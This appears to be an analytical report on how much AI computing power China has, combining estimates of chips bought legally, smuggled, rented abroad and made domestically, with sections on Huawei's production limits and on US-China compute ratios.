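Records that the House disclosed on 19 November show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. The companies would have owned these chips, so the figure doesn't directly measure renting, and applicants may ask for more than they expect to get. But the applications show that both companies were willing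 to put very large clusters outside China, which is some evidence that such clusters are useful to them.

### Does distance stop Chinese firms from training on rented chips?

In April ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese companies probably could not use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. If so, a million rented H100e would be much less useful to them than a million they could use for such training. A reader objected that latency should not matter for training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The author replied that latency was still a problem but agreed that the data rules were also a big barrier.

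Latency doesn't prevent a developer in Beijing from training a model in a Malaysian data centre. The chips need fast links because they constantly exchange corrections, but they are all in the same data centre. The developer only has to send the data, start the run and collect the finished model. Latency would matter if a company tried to split a single run between Malaysia and China.

Having to move data abroad slows a project down but doesn't make it impossible. The four engineers' company judged that an internet transfer could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but only 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The company also spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program beforehand, because it knew that big changes would be hard once the data had left China.

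Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on remote access to hit the large pretraining runs, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. This suggests that those runs can take place abroad. In ChinaTalk's November model, rented clusters make up a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models.

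## How many AI chips can China make, and have the controls sped that up?

Chinese developers also use AI chips designed by Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that about 904,000 H100e of these chips had been sold, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is about twice what China had bought legally from abroad. Huawei's Ascend line makes up more than three quarters of the domestic total.

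| Maker | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The other makers have sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but theirs are much weaker. Their chips also use different software and number formats, so developers cannot easily combine them in one large training run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, thinks they are still useful for experiments and for running finished models, which leaves Huawei's Ascend chips free for training.

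The unit counts come largely from company reports. ChinaTalk is less sure how much computing power each chip delivers, and the total is more likely to be too high than too low. For example, ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100, but *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well. Using 0.6 would lower the total by about 110,000 H100e.

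### How much Huawei makes in a year

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide about 880,000 H100e, almost as much as ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese chips sold up to April. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million much more powerful chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval.

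Earlier forecasts for 2026 were lower. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), gave a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei, compared with 6.89 million for all American chip companies. It counts five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, so the range is equivalent to 310,000 to 800,000 910Cs.

The bottom of that range came from SemiAnalysis, which had the highest estimate for 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends that year, while the Commerce Department was saying that China would make 200,000 AI chips in total. They forecast only 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 because they expected Huawei to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With enough HBM, they thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year.

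| Forecast for 2026 | Published | Huawei chips | Share of American computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 | about 1% |
| Institute for Progress | October 2025 | about 310,000 to 800,000 | 1% to 2% |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 1 million, or 2 million on aggressive assumptions | under 3%, or about 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

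The last two shares compare Huawei with Nvidia alone, so they would be a little lower against all American companies. The forecasts differ by a factor of five or more on the number of chips, but all put Huawei's output at a few per cent of American output.

Epoch AI's figure matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but it fits Huawei's expected revenue less well. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion. Across 1.5 million chips, that is about $8,000 each, half the price Epoch AI's researchers gave for the older 910B. Huawei may use many of its chips in its own cloud business, which might not count as sales, or it may be making fewer than 1.5 million.

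The forecasts rose because of Huawei's memory supply. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, with H100e calculated from its performance figures.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
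| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of inference, reading the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and little memory bandwidth.

The 950DT may arrive too late to add to Huawei's 2026 output. World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects mass production to begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Without the 950DT, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 720,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

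### Fabrication and yield

The first step in making an AI chip is to make the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A foundry prints many dies on a wafer, using light to draw the circuits. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep them out of China. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC will fit with the process it will use for Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this advantage through 2030.

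Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase in two years, to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

Many of the dies that SMIC prints do not work. The Institute for Progress cites yields (the share of chips that work) of 5% to 20% for Ascends, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Large dies suffer most, because defects land more or less at random and a bigger die is more likely to catch one. Epoch AI gives an example. If 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, and each measures 137 square millimetres, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. (The formula raises 0.7 to the power of 800/137.)

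This explains why Huawei cut the size of its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C, which has two, to about 400 in the Ascend 950. By the same formula, that raises the yield from 18% to 35%, and more of the smaller dies fit on each wafer. But the 950 has about half the H100's arithmetic power, which is less than the 910C had. McGuire noticed the drop in Huawei's published plans and suggested that the company was struggling to make advanced chips in China.

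The Institute for Progress estimates that, after adjusting for yield, the United States and its partners have 170 to 180 times China's capacity to make advanced logic dies. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply all the dies Huawei needed. Both could be right, because Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of dies.

### Memory and packaging

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that they bought 13 million stacks. Samsung of South Korea supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

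After that Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese makers, mainly CXMT, which only recently began producing HBM. CXMT should increase the wafers it allocates to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much arithmetic power per gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the HBM gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in arithmetic power per gigabyte rises to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve, so Nvidia still has about 100 times as much computing power.

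Based on this calculation, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1 million H100e of computing power in 2028, about 1% as much as Nvidia. The forecast assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would make about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The 1% also leaves out chips without HBM, like the 950PR, which provide over 40% of Huawei's computing power in the 2026 forecast. Epoch AI found no other such chip in Huawei's plans. But in September Huawei announced a 960DT for early 2027 and a 960PR for the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR also lacks HBM, 1% is probably too low.

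In the last step, packaging, a factory joins the logic dies and the memory on a shared base. One bad connection can ruin several good parts. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same space. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

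China is better placed in packaging than in fabrication or memory. Its firms have decades of experience, and American controls do not cover most of the machines for stacking one die on another. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Huawei is mass-producing a phone chip with stacked logic. Stacking AI chips will be much harder because their dies are larger and both dies in a stack have to work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

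### Chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei

Much of Huawei's supposedly domestic supply came from Taiwan. American rules prohibit TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) explains that TSMC's customer on paper was a Chinese company called Sophgo. Engineers who examined the chips found they matched the dies in Huawei's 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter and says it followed the rules.

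These dies could account for nearly all the Ascends sold so far. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the 1.25 million Ascends in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. The Institute for Progress noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of an Ascend had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and that China might not yet have made these chips in volume. Patel and colleagues, however, estimated that SMIC was also making Ascend dies by the million. Some of TSMC's dies were probably faulty or unused, so we can't tell from ChinaTalk's count how many Ascends contain them. But Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what China can make without foreign parts.

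In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) warned that another gap in the rules may still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. He did not say whether any had done so.

### When do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

A private Q&A between investors and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, leaked in July 2026. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham tested this ratio for the newsletter Tech Buzz China in August by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300.

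| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic, same number format | about 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Large training runs | 8 to 10 |

The ratio is reasonable for inference because generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is closest to Nvidia. Much of a model's later training is similar. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many trial answers and a program scores them. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI calculates that if the 950DT costs $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer similar memory bandwidth per dollar.

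The ratio is worse for Huawei in the first and largest stage of training, which depends on arithmetic and on fast links between chips. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster spends 30% of its peak arithmetic on useful training, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 chips, and then subtracts time lost to faults and restarts. The change from five to one on paper to eight or ten to one in practice implies that a Huawei cluster uses a share of its peak arithmetic about 40% to 50% smaller than an Nvidia cluster does. On Cunningham's assumptions, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to finish a training run that 50,000 GB300s could finish in about five.

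These numbers come from a model with few measurements behind it, and the 30% is Huawei's own figure.

H100e totals overstate how useful Huawei's chips are for training by even more than the paper comparison suggests. At 0.77 H100e, a 910C scores about a third of a GB300, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers only an eighth to a tenth of a GB300's performance in large training runs. By that estimate, its score is about two and a half to three times too high for such runs.

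Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips at full speed in one rack, while Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 this year. Chips far apart in the Huawei system share slower links, so its performance depends on how well software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. The 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's forecast would fill about 180 of these systems.

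### Did the controls give Huawei its home market?

Critics say the controls pushed Chinese customers to buy from Huawei, helping a rival grow. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that sanctions "forced Beijing inward, where it financed a full-stack alternative". Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell China a Blackwell chip called the B30A, and the Institute for Progress describes a related argument for allowing it, that Huawei would otherwise fill the demand. McGuire says concern about Huawei was part of the reason the Trump administration allowed H200 sales.

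Market shares support the critics. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Jensen Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Bernstein's more recent figure is 8%. Eric Xu says Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei can collect.

But these shares only cover sales inside China. Customers headquartered in China spent $12.4 billion with Nvidia in the six months to July 2026, slightly more than Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in the whole year. Some of that money paid for products other than AI chips, but much of the demand that Nvidia lost inside China seems to have moved to data centres abroad rather than to Huawei.

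Huawei has also invested heavily since the controls began. Patel and colleagues report that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, the company it created to copy foreign tools, has raised $2.8 billion. According to American Affairs, Chinese toolmakers are under growing pressure to improve, mainly because of competition with the United States over AI. But Huawei was already under separate American sanctions before 2022, so the AI chip rules can't explain all of its spending.

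The loss of Nvidia chips may have its largest effect on software. Developers know Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and find Huawei's equivalent, CANN, unstable and poorly documented. The controls could change that, according to Epoch AI, because as more work moves to Huawei's Ascend chips, developers find more faults, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become easier for the next customer to use. Huawei has sent engineers to help Baidu and Tencent convert their code, and DeepSeek recently released tools that make Ascends easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has barely started and that CANN is still years behind.

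Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance. China's 2017 plan for AI named hardware as a weakness, and Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls. But before 2022 most Chinese customers didn't want Chinese chips, and five years after the plan Nvidia still had about 90% of the market.

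Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia's chips, first the H20 and then the H200. It still limited imports through most of 2026, although Patel and colleagues had predicted that it would reverse course once Huawei ran out of memory, and in December 2025 McGuire had called the H20 restriction almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The continued limits suggest that looser American rules would not have won back much of Nvidia's old market. But ServerNews reports that Chinese officials began pushing companies towards local chips after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, so the controls may have helped cause the import limits.

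The strongest reply is that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. Xu says that Huawei cannot come close to meeting Chinese demand, and he does not expect supply to match demand worldwide until 2029, or later in China. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold in China takes no customer away from it. Huawei makes so few chips partly because of other American controls, on HBM and chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues' rough guess is that without a memory shortage Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026, more than three times what Epoch AI now expects it to make.

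Export controls on AI chips give Huawei more customers, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can supply. The second effect is probably larger for now, so the controls overall have most likely reduced China's chip output. The critics could still be right about the 2030s if Huawei keeps the customers and software it gains during the shortage once it can make enough chips.

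### What evidence would separate the two views?

Huawei's order books from 2024 would help show whether blocking Nvidia's H20 increased Huawei's sales. Chinese companies could buy the H20 lawfully that year, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei still shipped 507,000 Ascend chips. If Huawei sold all of them without cutting prices, competition from the H20 was not limiting its sales, and blocking the H20 did little to increase them. If it had unsold stock or offered large discounts, the critics have a stronger case. Comparing Ascend prices before and after a large delivery of H200s would provide a similar test, but Beijing's import limits have so far prevented such a delivery.

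Researchers could use investment records to test whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. They could compare SMIC's and CXMT's expansion plans from before October 2022 with what the companies built afterwards, and compare both with Chinese production of older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly leave alone. If only AI chip production accelerated sharply, that would suggest the controls caused it.

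Beijing's import limits matter less abroad, so Chinese companies' choices there already offer some evidence of which chips they prefer. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in South-East Asia, which suggests that they do not yet prefer Huawei's chips. But they were not choosing freely there either, because the United States treats using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world as a possible breach of its rules.

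## How much computing power does China have in total?

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Other well-known figures seem to contradict this, mostly because they differ on which chips to count. Estimates of China's share of world computing power include 5% and 15%. American commentators say the United States has ten or sixteen times as much as China. According to one newsletter, Western researchers have almost entirely missed the capacity that a Chinese ministry reports.

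### Adding the four sources

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk seems to have added the low ends together and the high ends together, as with its smuggling range. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of 2.2 million to 4 million.

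Later evidence changes three of the four figures, but the changes mostly cancel out. Epoch AI puts smuggling at 660,000 H100e, about 200,000 above the earlier figure. The figure for Chinese-made chips falls by about 110,000 if Huawei's Ascend 910C performs as DeepSeek's researchers reported. Rented chips probably numbered closer to 500,000 to 670,000 at the time. The revised total is about 2.5 million, well within ChinaTalk's interval.

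About 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, just over two thirds, come from chips that American companies designed. The Institute for Progress expects a similar share, about 65%, in 2027, according to ServerNews.

ChinaTalk's list covers only data-centre chips. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards for AI work in 2026. These cards perform just below the export limits. If each is worth 0.2 to 0.3 of an H100, a million would add 200,000 to 300,000 H100e.

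### Working backwards from what China runs

The day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, in which Nick Corvino estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to run their AI services. ChinaTalk says the two authors compared results only after both had finished.

Corvino first estimated how many chips are busy with inference at any moment. The largest item is businesses using AI models through their own software. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they use 290 trillion tokens a year, enough to keep about 41,000 H100s busy if each produces 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino added a guess for other American providers, assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones, and arrived at 50,000 H100e.

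He put recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on Douyin, at 30,000 H100e, and surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000. He trusts the last figure least, since China has 600 to 700 million cameras and there is almost no public information on military use. About 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e.

To estimate the computing power used for training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, because he suspects Chinese developers of understating their needs. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes China's companies and state laboratories carry out, and arrived at a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year.

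| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference at any moment | sum of the uses | 237,000 |
| Inference chips needed, if 55% are busy | 237,000 ÷ 0.55 | 431,000 |
| Training chips, if each trains for 2,336 hours a year | 298 million ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 |
| Minimum fleet | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Whole fleet, at 20% use | 558,000 ÷ 0.20 | 2.8 million |

The 2,336 hours are four months at 80% use. The last step multiplies the result by five, treating it as 20% of the fleet, to allow for chips that are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. The 20% is a guess based on conversations and on the range that other people use. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the fleet would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

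Those two results span nearly the same range as the interval from ChinaTalk's chip count. Corvino would have needed a utilisation rate of about 12% to match a count of 4.8 million, and 31% to match 1.8 million. The workload method could therefore have agreed with almost any total the chip count was likely to produce, so its agreement on 2.8 million is weak evidence that the total is right. Corvino says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

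The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips that are working at a given moment, but his 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he divided by 55% to allow for them. The working chips would be the 237,000 running inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing those 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

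If China had 2.8 million chips, only about 10% of its computing power would be in use at any moment. That seems unlikely, given the effort Chinese companies put into smuggling and renting more. More likely, China has fewer chips, uses them for more than Corvino listed, or both.

### China's share of the world's computing power

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies held. The figure covers chips that companies in mainland China bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a median of 400,000 H100 equivalents for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022. Adding about 700,000 from Huawei and 20,000 from AMD brings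 the total to about 1.1 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide.

When Epoch AI published China's share, the world total was about 1 million too high because of an error in the figures for Oracle. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction on 15 April, which raises China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. ChinaTalk's count without rented chips is also 1.8 million. The totals match partly by chance, because Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 more smuggled H100e than ChinaTalk, while ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Using the higher smuggling estimate and including the smaller makers gives about 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world total.

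ChinaTalk puts China's share at "about an eighth", though 2.8 million out of 20 million is 14%, which is closer to a seventh. That share includes rented chips, most of which Epoch AI would credit to the American and Asian cloud companies that own them. Adding ChinaTalk's share for China to Epoch AI's share for the United States would therefore count some chips twice.

Epoch AI's customs study puts China's share of computing power at about 10%, counting by location. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives more detail from the study, which runs to June 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures suggest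 that China's share of total computing power has been shrinking even as the total grows.

The highest of these estimates of China's share is 15%, from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. It gives the rest of the world 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States, five times China's share. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same five-to-one US lead in AI supercomputers. Counts of supercomputers depend on finding individual sites, which is harder in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's list of clusters, warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the list includes only verified systems.

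### What China's official figures mean

Chinese officials measure computing power in exaflops, each equal to a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to, put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. On 22 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 1,882 exaflops, according to *The Dark Pool* in China AI Dispatch, a newsletter that follows Chinese-language technology news. *The Dark Pool* argues that if the figure is accurate, China's capacity "exceeds Western estimates by several orders of magnitude".

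The newsletter reports the ministry's figure without its number format, which matters because a chip performs far fewer operations per second on 32-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, half as many at 16 bits and only 67 trillion at 32 bits. The table converts the official figures by assuming that all of China's chips slow down in the same way.

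| If the official figure is in | 1,590 exaflops (end of 2025) | 1,882 exaflops (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 0.8 million H100e | 0.95 million H100e |
| 16-bit operations | 1.6 million H100e | 1.9 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations | 24 million H100e | 28 million H100e |

The 32-bit reading can't be right, because chip companies had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that Beijing did use 32 bits for its 2025 national computing target of 300 exaflops, but on that reading China would have reached more than five times its target. The 8-bit reading is too low, because legal purchases and Huawei's sales alone come to 1.1 million H100e.

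That leaves 16 bits, which gives 1.6 million at the end of 2025, a little below the outside estimates for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by 8-bit performance, but the conversion is still fair. Most AI chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their scores relative to the H100 are about the same in both formats.

The officials and the outside researchers also count different machines. According to China AI Dispatch, the ministry's figure covers all the AI computing power registered with Chinese authorities, including city surveillance and management systems and commercial cloud clusters. It presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Owners may not register smuggled chips, which would make the true total inside China several hundred thousand H100e higher. But the official figure probably includes older and weaker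 processors that ChinaTalk does not count. None of these differences would change the total by a factor of ten, let alone by several orders of magnitude.

China AI Dispatch finds the figure startling partly because it is six times the total it gives for the Top500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. That comparison is almost no help in estimating China's AI computing power, because the Top500 ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, where an H100 reaches only about a thirtieth of its 16-bit speed, and few companies submit their AI clusters.

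The two official figures are roughly four months apart and differ by 18%. At 16-bit precision, that is a gain of about 290,000 H100e. The gain is plausible because Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make about 880,000 H100e in 2026, but the two agencies may not count the same machines.

### How the total has grown in 2026

The Institute for Progress estimated in October that Chinese companies had 4.6 million H100e from all four sources, and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. ChinaTalk's November model implies about 6 million.

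The lower figure is easier to reconstruct. Rented chips make up about 24% of it, which leaves 3.5 million H100e. Adding three sources of 2026 supply to the 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 would give the same total: up to 0.9 million from Huawei's production, about 0.5 million from smuggling at the 2025 pace, and about 0.1 million from licensed H200s.

ChinaTalk's figure is 1.3 million higher. Nvidia servers that Chinese companies bought for their own data centres abroad could account for up to about 560,000 of the difference, and graphics cards for perhaps 300,000. Smuggled chips could account for the rest if SemiAnalysis is right that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China.

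| Estimate | Date | What it counts | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | end of 2025 | open purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | about 1.1 million | not given |
| The same plus smuggling, from Epoch AI | end of 2025 | chips in China, without smaller Chinese makers | about 1.8 million | 1.4 to 2.7 million (smuggling uncertainty only) |
| Official figure, read at 16 bits | end of 2025 | AI computing power reported by the government | about 1.6 million | 0.8 million if 8-bit |
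| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | April 2026 | chips in China | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3 million |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | all four sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, from workloads | April 2026 | chips needed for the AI that China runs | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million |
| Official figure, read at 16 bits | April 2026 | AI computing power registered in China | about 1.9 million | 0.95 million if 8-bit |
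| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | all four sources | 4.6 million | not given |
| ChinaTalk, implied | November 2026 | all computing power Chinese companies can use | about 6 million | not given |

If the world total has grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025, it was about 43 million H100e at the end of October 2026. China's share, including rented chips, would then be 11% based on the Institute for Progress's figure and 14% based on ChinaTalk's.

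### Ten times, sixteen times, and OpenAI alone

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the United States has "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China" and argues that America could therefore put ten times as many AI "workers" into its economy. It gives no calculation for the figure, and a chart in the same article shows the United States with 77% of the world's computing power and China with 12%, a ratio of just over six. Epoch AI's customs study gives a ratio of a little over seven. Counting by owner and leaving out smuggled chips gives at least 13, because five American companies own over 70% of the world total and Chinese companies own just over 5%. Ten is within the range of defensible answers, but it is too high for a comparison of what each country can use.

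80,000 Hours puts America's lead over China at sixteen times, without saying what the ratio compares. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) and ServerNews both trace the number to the Institute for Progress and say it refers to computing power for training. It can't describe total computing power, because the same institute estimates that China has 4.6 million H100e, and sixteen times that is 74 million, far more than the whole world had. A ratio for training can be much larger than a ratio of totals, partly because Huawei's chips lose more of their rated performance in large training runs than Nvidia's do. 80,000 Hours also says that America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but that ratio compares only production and leaves out everything China buys, smuggles or rents.

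Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That nearly equals the 1.8 million H100e inside China, counting smuggled chips.

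But OpenAI rents almost all its computing power, so a fair comparison would also include what Chinese companies rent. On that basis, OpenAI had 60% to 70% as much computing power as China. Even this compares one company's data centres with a Chinese total that includes computing power used for video recommendations and surveillance.

OpenAI's computing power may since have grown relative to China's. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would give it about four times as much computing power as a year earlier, or almost 7 million H100e, which is more than either recent estimate for all of China.

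## Which chips were China's leading models trained on?

Chinese developers probably pre-trained most of their leading models on Nvidia chips. Several models released since April 2026 appear to have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company is not allowed to sell to China. The strongest example of a model trained on Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, a large model from the food-delivery company Meituan, though it performs worse than the leading models. DeepSeek, the start-up behind China's best-known models, is now reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei's Ascend chips.

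Much of the disagreement comes from the word "training", which covers both pre-training, the long first stage, and post-training, in which the developer improves the model with worked examples and reinforcement learning. Huawei's Ascend chips are much better suited to post-training, so a company can truthfully say it trains on them while doing all its pre-training on Nvidia chips. The table covers pre-training only.

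| Model | Likely hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Nvidia H800 | Strong: the company's own report, and traces in the model that match the Hopper generation |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell | Fairly strong: traces in the models, an unnamed US official, unnamed sources |
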